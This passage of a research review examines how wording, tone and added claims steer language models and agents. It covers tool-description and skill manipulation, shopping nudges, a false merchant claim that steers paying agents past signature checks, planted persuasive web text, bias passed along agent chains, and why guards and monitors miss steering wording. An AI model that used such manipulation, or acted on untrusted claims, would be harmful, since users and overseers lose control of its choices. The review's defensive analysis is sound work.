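All these experiments made the model choose between two answers, but models often choose a neutral option when one is offered. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models chose one of these neutral options in 48% to 100% of cases, and Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends". *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) offered a balanced option between selfish and generous choices in a pilot study, but removed it because every model picked it every time.

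This matters for the main case because log-odds between "yes" and "no" don't measure how likely a third answer would be. Suppose Qwen3-8B would say "it depends" 95% of the time and divide the remaining 5% between "no" and "yes" in the original proportions. If the paraphrases changed only that division, "yes" would rise from 0.3% to 5%, and few people would notice. The paraphrases might also change how often the model says "it depends", but the experiment did not measure that. Guo and colleagues found that hints also shift log-odds regularly with four options, so the additive pattern is not just a product of two-answer questions. Some agents also have only two options, like the models in the experiment, such as an agent that can only restart a database or wait.

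The questions also had no stakes, and the prompts contained no facts that could settle them. A model has no reason to prefer 5 to 7, so even a weak cue can decide its answer. Under the additive law, strong evidence would add a large term without shrinking the cues' terms, so the cues would change the answer less often. Nobody has shown that these cues' terms stay the same size when the prompt contains real evidence.

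A near-certain answer can also stay the same after a large shift in log-odds, and such answers may be getting more common. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger and newer models in the Llama and Qwen families gave more polarised answers to moral dilemmas. But certainty can itself be an effect of wording. With one version of the story, Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 0.000024%, which on its own would suggest that rewording couldn't change the answer. With another version the probability was 99.93%, a steering range of 22.5.

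Finally, even for the closed models, the researchers used between 2,500 and 12,000 random prompts for each combination, whereas someone who sends a single message to an unfamiliar agent usually sees at most one reply. This is less of an obstacle for animal lists and some paraphrases, because their effects transfer between models and a sender could study an open model instead. The cues also have to work in a prompt whose other text the sender can't see, but in a separate test the effects of individual animals stayed nearly the same when the researchers reworded the text around the list. Boix-Adsera and Tessler conclude that, if nobody finds a way to detect or remove such cues, agents that need guarantees may have to exchange messages in a formal language.

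## Whether tone changes decisions or only test scores

The neutral, urgent and reassuring summaries in the incident example differ only in tone, and the three views predict different effects. If sensitivity to wording is mostly measurement error, changing the tone should change answers hardly more often than rerunning the same prompt. If wording is evidence, tone should matter when it depends on facts the reader needs, as when a frightened patient writes urgently, but not when a rude person asks an exam question. If small effects add up, tone is one more cue that shifts the log-odds slightly, which would rarely change the answer to a question the model reliably gets right but could change a close decision. Most experiments on tone have used exam questions, so they are a weak test of this last prediction.

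### Politeness and accuracy

In the best-known study, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history. They tested each question with no added sentence (neutral) and with a very polite, polite, rude or very rude sentence before it. GPT-4o answered every version ten times with a single letter. Its accuracy rose at each step from very polite (80.8%) through neutral (82.2%) to very rude (84.8%).

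The four-point difference is two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar report very small p-values, but they calculated them from ten runs that all used the same questions. At best, this shows that GPT-4o would repeat the pattern on those 50 questions. To generalize to other questions, they would need a test that treats the questions as the sample. If the very rude prompts corrected two answers without making any others wrong, such a test would give a p-value of 0.5.

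*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared very polite, neutral and very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. It used 1,446 questions from six subjects and calculated the uncertainty from differences between questions. Of 54 comparisons within subjects, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law, and in each the neutral prompt scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher than the very polite or very rude one.

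Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects of tone mostly fade when they pool results across subjects. The effects do shrink, but 3 of the 18 pooled comparisons were still significant, and in all three the very rude prompts did worse. Llama lost 1.9 points on the humanities questions, which is small but hard to dismiss as noise. Dobariya and Kumar found the opposite effect, with rude prompts doing better.

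Sample size explains much of this disagreement. Suppose a change of tone alters whether the model is right on one question in ten, with changes from right to wrong as common as changes from wrong to right. The difference in accuracy between the two tones then has a standard error of 4.5 points with 50 questions and 0.8 points with 1,446. Chance could therefore easily produce a four-point difference in the smaller study, but would very rarely do so in the larger one.

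Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reran the original 50 questions in a follow-up with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 82.6% with very rude ones and 80.4% with neutral ones, which was the lowest score. The original pattern therefore did not repeat. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two studies, or the settings may have differed.

They also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. Accuracy varied across tones by about 2 points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 11 to 12 points for the cheaper GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Compared with the neutral prompt, Flash Lite answered 59 fewer questions correctly when flattered, and GPT-5-nano answered about 63 fewer correctly when threatened. Gaps this large are statistically significant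 even when the questions are treated as the sample, so tone can affect some models' scores. GPT-5-nano is newer than GPT-4o, but its accuracy varied more, which doesn't fit the idea that sensitivity to tone simply shrinks over time.

The subject of the question may matter too, but the evidence is limited. The most sensitive subjects in the follow-up included law, as in the study by Cai and colleagues, but also formal logic, physics and mathematics. Each subject had only ten questions, and the largest differences amounted to about two of them.

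### Longer answers and higher costs

Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models 570 MMLU questions and told them to reason step by step before choosing an answer. They also wrote one new opening sentence for each tone. In the table, each spread is the highest average among the seven tones minus the lowest. The spread in reply length is given as a percentage of the longest average.

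| Model | Accuracy spread, letter only | Best tone | Accuracy spread, with reasoning | Best tone | Spread in reply length, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | Neutral | 1.2 points | Rude | 23% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | Neutral | 0.8 points | Very rude | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | Threatening | 2.5 points | Neutral | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | Polite | 3.0 points | Neutral | 44% |

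The best tone changed for every model. Neutral prompts went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these scores are not a good basis for choosing a tone. The two large accuracy spreads mostly disappeared. Written reasoning is a likely cause, since it also reduced the effect of framing in the voting experiment, but the new opening sentences may have contributed.

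Reply length varied much more than accuracy. Longer replies cost more because companies charge for each token, a word or piece of a word, that a model writes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Fortune* (*Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*) that tone changed the amount of output by as much as 44.3%. That figure is correct for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite sentence and 1,222 after the neutral one. The difference is 44.3% of the longer reply, or 80% of the shorter one. The figure was 13% to 23% for the other three models.

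Kumar told *Fortune* that rude and threatening language produces shorter replies, while politeness and flattery produce longer ones. The two OpenAI models broadly fit this description. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest replies after the threat, and Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude sentence than after the neutral one.

The opening sentences also differed in what they asked for. The neutral one requested a single letter, the rude one told the model not to add text, and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. Flash Lite gave its shortest replies after the request for a single letter and its longest after the request for care. These are differences in content, and a person would respond to them too. The flattering and very polite sentences contained no such request, and reply lengths differed by less than 4% between them in every model. Because both are friendly,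 this comparison can't isolate the effect of rudeness. Still, the instructions probably account for a good part of the cost effect.

Kumar and Dobariya also looked at individual answers. Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong after the rude sentence that it got right after the neutral one. Its overall scores differed by only 17 questions, so 8 must have changed in the other direction. One of the 25 was a business ethics question that had lost most of its text, leaving two words and four answer options, each a combination of numbered statements that were missing. After the rude sentence, the model replied that it couldn't determine the answer. After the neutral one, it guessed at the missing statements and picked the option in the answer key. The test rewarded the guess, but an agent with incomplete instructions would often do better to stop and say so.

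### Style in patients' messages

Medical advice is a better test because a patient might act on the answer. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, collected about 200 patient questions, some attached to synthetic summaries of cancer cases and others from a Reddit forum. They made nine altered versions of each, changing the patient's gender, style or typing in ways meant to preserve the clinical facts. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times.

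Gourabathina and colleagues also used the smaller Llama model to label whether all four models' answers advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or receive some further clinical resource. Advice varies even when the message stays the same, so they subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs of the original. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the changes of style and typing. Its last column uses only the cases for which they had a reliable clinician's judgment.

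| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

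Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, because improvements on some of them offset errors on others. An evaluator who looked only at that score would have concluded that style was harmless. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test such models on medical exam questions and then use them for different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

Colourful language had the largest effect in every column, but the results for colourful and uncertain language are the least convincing. The smaller Llama model produced both sets of rewrites, and the colourful versions were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so some rewrites may have changed more than tone. The results for spacing, capitals and spelling are more convincing because simple programs made those changes.

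In a second experiment, the models diagnosed about 1,300 cases from written descriptions and simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every change, whether it altered the patient's gender or only the capital letters. Such different changes had oddly similar effects, so some other difference between the original and altered runs may have contributed.

Doctors may also respond to style, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians. It found that when the clinical content was the same, the models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did in response to gender and language style. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) examined the tone of someone else's opinion included in the query. It describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as sensitive to both the tone and the claimed expertise behind that opinion,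 and advises users of Gemini 1.5 Flash to avoid assertive phrasing.

### Warmth between negotiating agents

In a negotiation, the reader of each message decides whether to concede, hold out or leave. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents in a tournament. The agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

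Warm agents reached deals more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. They got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. In the rental and job negotiations, warm agents still scored higher overall because an agent that failed to reach a deal received only 500 of a possible 3,500 points.

An invented example shows how much depends on that fallback. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 1,500 points per deal, while a dominant agent reaches one 60% of the time and earns 1,800 per deal.

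| Points without a deal | Warm agent's average | Dominant agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,300 | 1,280 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,480 |

Neither agent behaves differently in the second row, but the dominant one now does better. The researcher Jared Curhan also says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will stay at the table anyway, in Walsh's article about the published version of the study, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

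The tournament doesn't show that a warm tone caused the counterparts to agree. Participants chose their own instructions, and someone who asked for a warm agent may also have asked for a flexible one. Such an agent would reach more deals and earn less from each because it accepted worse terms. Comparing only completed deals is also a problem because, if dominant agents drive away their most resistant counterparts, the deals they complete will tend to be with easier ones.

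The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, but the larger sample doesn't remove these problems. A later paper, *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), proposes that researchers set warmth and dominance themselves and pair agents at every combination of levels. It cautions that a step from 60 to 70 on a warmth scale may not equal a step from 70 to 80, and that the results may depend on the underlying model. To test tone, researchers would also need to fix the offers so that only the language around them varied.

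### When tone is evidence

An insult before a multiple-choice question is not evidence about which option is correct, so it should not change a good reader's choice. It may still be a reason to keep the reply short, since an impatient person probably wants a quick answer.

A patient's tone is harder to classify. Suppose that 30% of patients who need to see a doctor write dramatically, compared with 20% of those who don't. A reader who thought a patient had a 50% chance of needing a doctor should raise that to 60% if the message is dramatic. If dramatic language is a sign of severity, it should lead to more care. But in the experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, colourful language produced the most cases in which models wrongly told patients to manage at home.

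Perhaps the models have learned to take dramatic writers less seriously. That might reflect how people write about these patients, but it would be a poor reason to deny them care. Extra spaces are easier to judge because they have no plausible connection with how ill someone is. The changes in advice that followed the extra spaces are errors on the information view. The measurement view doesn't explain them either, since they remained after the researchers subtracted ordinary variation between runs.

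Warmth in a negotiation is evidence if friendly agents are more likely to compromise or keep their promises. That may well have been true in the tournament, so an agent that kept talking to a friendly counterpart could have been acting sensibly. It would be mistaken to do so if the counterpart's operator had added the friendliness for effect and left its negotiating limits unchanged.

### An experiment that would separate the views

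A decisive experiment would keep the facts the same, vary the tone and require an action with consequences, such as restarting a database or sending a patient to hospital. Each tone would need several wordings so that the result didn't depend on one sentence, and none should include a request for speed, care or brevity. The researchers would run each text repeatedly to measure how much the decisions vary by chance, but count each case, rather than each run, as one observation. If a change of tone altered one decision in ten, about 870 cases would give them an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 3 percentage points towards one action.

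The models would also have to be current. All the models in the studies above date from 2025 or earlier, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that GPT-4o is no longer available to most users. The same design would work for testing a guard that reads polite and blunt versions of one request.

The researchers could test whether readers use tone as evidence by adding a record of the sender's past messages. In half the cases, the ratio of urgent to calm messages in the record would be twice as high before real emergencies as before false alarms. In the other half, the ratio would be the same before both. A reader that used tone well would have log-odds of acting about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher after an urgent message than after a calm one in the first half, and no higher in the second. If the measurement view is right, changing the tone in the second half should change the action no more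 often than rerunning the same message does. If tone acts as a fixed cue, urgent wording should raise the log-odds by a similar amount in both halves, including in clear cases where the action stays the same.

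## Whether wording changes what agents choose, buy and pass on

Researchers have begun to test agents on actions they can count, such as which tool an agent calls or which product it puts in a shopping cart. Some of the effects are very large, but most of these experiments add a sentence to a description instead of rewording it, and the added sentence usually makes a claim. If two tools differ only in that one description mentions an expert's recommendation, an agent that picks that tool is responding to content, even if the claim is false. The results are evidence about wording only where the researchers also changed a text without adding to it.

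### Two copies of the same tool

An agent usually chooses a tool based on the tool's name, a short description and a list of the inputs it accepts. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 658 requests that each needed one tool. For each request, they offered two copies of the tool and edited the description of one. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often a model called each copy with correct inputs. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model could call both copies or neither.

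| Edit to one description | Edited copy used | Original copy used |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of superiority, with a request to use the tool | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Claim that a well-known company trusts it | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Example of use | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Claim about the number of users | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Longer rewrite | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| Professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |
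| Casual tone | 46.5% | 43.9% |

The two changes of tone were the only edits meant to change just the wording, and each gave the edited copy an advantage of 2.6 points. The claim of superiority gave it an advantage of nearly 75 points. The longer rewrites are harder to classify because they may contain details that the original left out.

The order of the tools may have hidden some of tone's influence, so a gap of 2.6 points doesn't prove that the influence is small. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. As an invented example, suppose that being listed first adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing a tool, being listed second subtracts 3, and a better tone adds 0.5. An agent would choose the tool with the better tone 97% of the time when it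 came first and 8% when it came second, or 52% on average. With no preference for either position, the agent would choose that tool 62% of the time.

GPT-4o also wrote each change of tone without searching for the most effective version, so the rewrites are closer to random paraphrases than to the aligned wordings that the additive law describes.

The reasoning model in the test, o4-mini, was the most sensitive to claims of superiority. It used the copy with the claim in 87.2% of cases and the original in none, while with a professional tone the split was only 45.1% to 40.7%. In the experiments on voting and gambles, reasoning was associated with smaller framing effects. The two findings are compatible, because even weak evidence is a reason to prefer one of two identical tools, and a model that reasons may be more likely to use it. The mistake is to trust whoever wrote the tool description.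 As Faghih and colleagues point out, nothing in current protocols ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest giving agents a record of how each tool has performed.

Adding more claims did not always help. With o4-mini, a description that combined six of the edits produced a split of only 45.4% to 37.8%, a far smaller gap than the claim of superiority produced alone.

*ToolTweak* (2025) reports a repeat of the basic experiment, in which models called the edited tools up to about 6.5 times as often as the originals. After an objective paraphrase of the descriptions, the models called the edited tools slightly less often than the originals. Such a paraphrase would normally leave out a boast, so this also suggests that the advantage came from the claim rather than its exact wording.

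### Agent skills

An *agent skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. People share skills through public registries such as ClawHub, which offered about 64,000 in May 2026. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 skills from ClawHub, in categories such as travel, tax and health, and made four edited versions of each. Each version worked the same as the original but had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told agents to choose it, presented it as up to date, or presented it as secure.

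For each skill, four models, including GPT-5, chose between the original and an edited version on five realistic requests, for a total of 2,000 trials per model. They chose the edited version 77.6% of the time on average, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose it more than 80% of the time. Edits that exaggerated a skill's abilities or gave direct instructions had the strongest effects.

Since all four edits add a claim or an instruction, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The 77.6% may also overstate the sentences' effect. In Saha and colleagues' printed examples, the edited skill has "-pro" added to its name, and in their sample test scenario it is listed first. They don't report swapping the order. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 identical tools, order alone produced a larger split than the 77.6% here. The sentences probably had some effect of their own,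 because choices varied with the kind of sentence, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

An agent can choose only from the skills that a search returns, and registries often rank skills by embedding similarity to the search term. Saha and colleagues used an automated search to find about 20 tokens that would raise a skill's score when added to its file. The edited file outranked the original in 86% of comparisons under one of OpenAI's embedding models, and it reached the top ten in its category in 80% of cases. In a simulation of ClawHub's ranking, which also counts downloads, it outranked the original 74% of the time.

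The printed examples of these additions are strings of loosely related or unrelated words that make no claim about the skill. They are more like the irrelevant cues that Boix-Adsera and Tessler studied than the boasts are, but they influence an embedding model rather than the agent.

### Shopping with equal prices and ratings

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models as shoppers on a copy of an online store, in more than 80,000 trials. An agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. In some trials, an extra line under one product's title mentioned an expert's recommendation, high sales, limited availability or a special offer. Psychologists call such messages *nudges* because they influence a choice without removing any option.

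The table shows how much a nudge changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, averaged over ten nudges. Two of the nudges gave reasons against the product, so the researchers reversed the sign for those.

| Shopper | Similar prices and ratings | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
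| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

For GPT-5, the effect was four times as large when the two products had the same price and rating. A clear difference between the options can hide an agent's sensitivity to wording, as happens with other near-certain answers.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their figures for nudges don't support this. Thirty people made 50 choices each with the original pairs, and 9 of the 17 models responded less to the nudges than they did. The people never chose between products with equal prices and ratings, so there is no human comparison for the shifts of around 50 points. People too might rely on a recommendation when nothing else separated two products.

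All ten nudges add information, if true, so a change of choice need not be an error. Some, such as a two-for-one offer or a no-returns policy, change how good the deal is. The strongest nudge was a recommendation from a named review site, followed by the two-for-one offer. Viewing order is more clearly irrelevant, but it also influenced choices. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by about 90 points in every condition, while most models leaned towards the second when prices and ratings were equal.

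In a further test on six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user. When it described a user who distrusts expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no effect. When it described a user who values them, the agents followed the nudges nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. The models therefore adjusted the weight of a claim to the user's wishes, as the information view predicts. If they had been responding to the nudges as fixed cues, the nudges would have kept most of their effect. But the adjustment was crude, since one stated preference could largely override price and rating.

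### Valid signatures on a steered purchase

When an agent pays as well as chooses, a merchant has a direct financial reason to influence it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google maintains, uses three signed records for a purchase: the user's request, the contents of the cart and the payment. The signatures let every party confirm that the transaction is approved and unaltered. They don't cover why the agent chose a product, and the merchant writes the product descriptions that the agent reads before choosing.

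Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, added one factual claim to a merchant's text, about stock or which product had replaced another. The claim contained no instruction, but it gave the agent a reason to recommend the more expensive of two suitable products. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. In a test across ten languages, the attack succeeded in 81.1% of trials. The success rate was 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese, 80.6% in English and 44.4% in Russian.

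A translation replaces every word but keeps the claim, so a high success rate across ten languages suggests that the claim matters more than any particular phrasing. The lower rate in Russian may be due to the language itself, a less convincing translation, or the model being weaker in Russian. The published margin of error implies about 36 trials per language, enough to show that Russian and German differ but too few to measure the gap precisely.

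The resulting carts listed a real product at its displayed price, from the merchant that offered it. Louck and colleagues ran their structural checks on 68 such carts and rejected none. The checks worked as designed, because a cart the agent fills after reading a false claim can be identical to one the user wanted.

As a remedy, they propose that the agent ask for confirmation when it picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user has set no budget. This rule necessarily flagged all 68 carts, because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user set no budget. It would miss a merchant who used false claims to promote the cheapest product.

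Models differed widely in how readily they accepted the claim, with success rates of 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models, 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 declined the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about availability or suggested a third product. Asking the merchant would not help much if the merchant had made the false claim. A model that ignored every claim about stock would also pass this test but would serve users badly when the cheaper product really was unavailable.

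Models resisted instructions more easily. Recent Claude Opus models followed a direct instruction to promote a product in only 3% to 4% of scenarios. But instructions still work on some agents. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that persuasive text planted on copies of popular websites diverted agents in 25% of tasks on average.

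Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant and found that whether the same sentence steered it depended on whether the sentence came from the user or a web page. When someone pasted their strongest sentence into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing the sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials, which it never did when the page lacked the sentence. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The assistant seems to have been more careful with text from the user than with text from the website, even though the website was less trustworthy.

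### Neutral, hedged and confident statements

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, asked five agents to judge whether claims were true, and put false passages among their search results in three styles: formal prose with citations and statistics, neutral prose like a news agency report, and informal rumour with hedges. The figures below are the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

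| Search results | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| No false passages | 7.9% |
| Rumour | 36.9% |
| Formal | 42.4% |
| Neutral | 54.8% |

False content raised the error rate by at least 29 points in every style, and the most effective style raised it 18 points more than the least effective. The neutral style misled each of the five agents most often, so the pattern doesn't come from one unusual model. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept openly persuasive text. But the styles also differ in content. A rumour that admits uncertainty deserves less trust, and a formal passage may contain an invented citation that makes a model less likely to accept it.

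Zhan and colleagues also wrote pairs of statements of similar length (within 5%) that differed only in confidence, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". The agents misjudged true claims in 14.5% of the hedged cases and 6.8% of the confident ones. For false claims, the rates were 43.1% and 45.7%. The researchers read this as a bias against honest scientific language.

The evidence for such a bias is weak. The rates for each agent imply only 10 to 15 claims per condition, so the figures for true claims amount to about 10 errors in 69 verdicts and 5 in 73, a gap that could easily be chance. Two agents, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, account for all the increase.

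The effect, if real, could be a reasonable response to hedging. A hedge tells the reader how strong the evidence is, so a reader should believe a hedged claim a little less. Such a reader would reject more true claims and accept fewer false ones, which matches the direction of both differences in the experiment. A fair test would check whether the agents lower their confidence by the right amount, given how often hedged claims turn out to be true.

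These five agents are all old now. Zhan and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the condition where half the search results were false. On average, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the older ones. Zhan and colleagues did not repeat the comparisons of style or confidence, so we don't know whether neutral prose is also the most persuasive to newer agents.

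### Bias passed from agent to agent

An influence on the first agent in a pipeline might spread to the others. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) built a chain of six Qwen2.5-7B agents. They told the first agent to favour a particular three-digit number and to share that preference. Earlier tests had shown that favouring this number made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. Each agent then passed a message to the next, and afterwards they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

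Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, sometimes by a large factor, so the selected numbers should be compared with random ones. For the median of the ten animals tested, the first agent named the target about 5 times as often with the selected numbers as with random numbers. The ratio was about 2.3 for the second agent, 1.5 for the fourth and 1.3 for the sixth, so most of the decline occurred between the first and second agents. The difference was statistically significant for 6 of the 10 animals at the fourth agent, 5 at the fifth and 3 at the sixth.

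The influence on truthfulness was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues selected some numbers that raised the model's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions and others that lowered it. After a conversation between three agents, the gap in accuracy between the two sets was 1.0 point for the first agent and 0.4 points (about 3 of the 684 questions) for the third. With both sets, accuracy was below the 78.7% that the model scored with neutral instructions and no conversation. The test didn't include random numbers for comparison, so it can't show whether the numbers selected for lowering accuracy made the agents less truthful than any other conversation about numbers would have. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* referred to "viral misalignment", but the version at the International Conference on Machine Learning refers to spreading biases, which describes the evidence better.

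The number was visible in the messages, and only its connection with the animal was hidden. That connection differs between models, so mixing models in a chain would probably interrupt the effect. The experimenters also had to control the first agent's standing instructions. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that an ordinary message could start the same process, since ordinary messages carried it from the second agent onwards, but they did not test this.

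Agents can also spread ideas openly. *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 study of goals and beliefs that agents persuade one another to adopt, reports that such ideas can take over a group and survive in files after the agents' memories are reset. It also reports that the ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about them. A similar warning would probably help less against the number, because an agent can recognise an attempt at persuasion more easily than an association it doesn't know it has.

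### Changes of wording and changes of content

The table sorts the main results by what differed between the versions and gives a check that would treat those versions as the same.

| Result | What differed | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of tool descriptions (Faghih and colleagues) | Wording alone | A comparison of meaning |
| Confidence of claims (Zhan and colleagues) | Stated strength of the evidence | A comparison of the main claim |
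| Style of false passages (Zhan and colleagues) | Wording, citations and hedges | A comparison of the main claim |
| Claims about tools and skills (Faghih and colleagues, Saha and colleagues) | An added claim or instruction | A test of what the tool or skill does |
| Nudges to shoppers (Cherep and colleagues) | An added claim or offer | A comparison of listed prices and ratings |
| False claim to a paying agent (Louck and colleagues) | An added claim | The signatures and the cart checks |
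| Bias passed along a chain (Weckbecker and colleagues) | A seemingly unrelated number | A search for the animal's name |

Only the change in the tone of tool descriptions altered wording alone, and its average effect was small. The largest effects on what agents chose or bought came from claims that the relevant check did not examine. A builder can address some of these effects by giving the agent a better source, such as a record of a tool's past performance or a stock record the merchant doesn't control. An outside record can't correct the effect of tone, because changing the tone adds no claim to verify.

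None of these experiments tested the third view's main prediction about agents, because none searched for the combination of harmless rewordings that an agent prefers most. The search for text that raises a skill's ranking came closest, but it targeted an embedding model and added words instead of rewording the description.

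## Whether filters and monitors notice the wording that moves the agent

A guard can block a steering message and still allow its neutral version only if the wording that changes the agent's decision also changes the guard's verdict. Researchers usually test guards for the opposite property, rewording a text and counting any change in the verdict as an error. This test measures only the guard's reaction, but whether a guard catches steering depends on how both it and the agent react to the same rewording.

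| | Agent's decision stays the same | Agent's decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard's verdict stays the same | The rewording has no effect | The influence passes unnoticed |
| Guard's verdict changes | The guard is inconsistent | The guard stops the influence, if it now blocks the message |

The incident example belongs in the top right. Suppose the company's guard gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks messages that score 0.5 or above. The scores used here are hypothetical.

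| Summary | Guard's score | Verdict | Agent's probability of restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.04 | Allow | 0.20 |
| Urgent | 0.05 | Allow | 0.65 |

The urgent wording raises the guard's log-odds by 0.23 and the agent's log-odds of restarting by 2.0. The guard is working as designed, since neither message contains an instruction or a suspicious claim. A threshold between 0.04 and 0.05 would separate these two messages, but it would also block every harmless message that scored 0.05. A guard that checked actions instead of messages wouldn't help, because a restart is permitted and looks the same whichever message led to it. A monitor that counted restarts might eventually detect a rise from 20 in 100 messages to 65 in 100, but it couldn't identify which restarts were unnecessary.

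A very consistent guard can respond to only a few of the agent's changes. Let *A* be the event that a rewording changes the agent's decision and *G* the event that it changes the guard's verdict. Then

$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(G \cap A)}{P(A)} \le \frac{P(G)}{P(A)}$$

If rewording changes the agent's decision in 10% of cases and the guard's verdict in 1.4%, the guard's verdict changes in at most 14% of the cases where the agent's decision changes. The share is 14% only if the agent's decision changes every time the guard's verdict does. If the two changes are independent, the guard's verdict changes in 1.4% of those cases.

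### Rewording the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that approve or block each tool call before an agent makes it. They used 1,220 steps, labelled safe or unsafe, from agents that handled bank accounts, travel bookings, Slack messages and office work. At each step the guard sees the user's request, the history so far and the proposed action. The researchers changed only the 58 user requests.

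They reworded each request in English in six ways: one version had typing errors, one used different vocabulary, one was terse, one was polite and long, one was casual, and one was written by a person. They also translated it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, though they did not run every guard on the Swahili and Amharic versions. A control version changed only blank spaces. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when only the wording changes, and the last two columns below show how many percentage points it was above the control's.

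| Guard | Flip rate with the control (%) | Excess, English rewordings | Excess, translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
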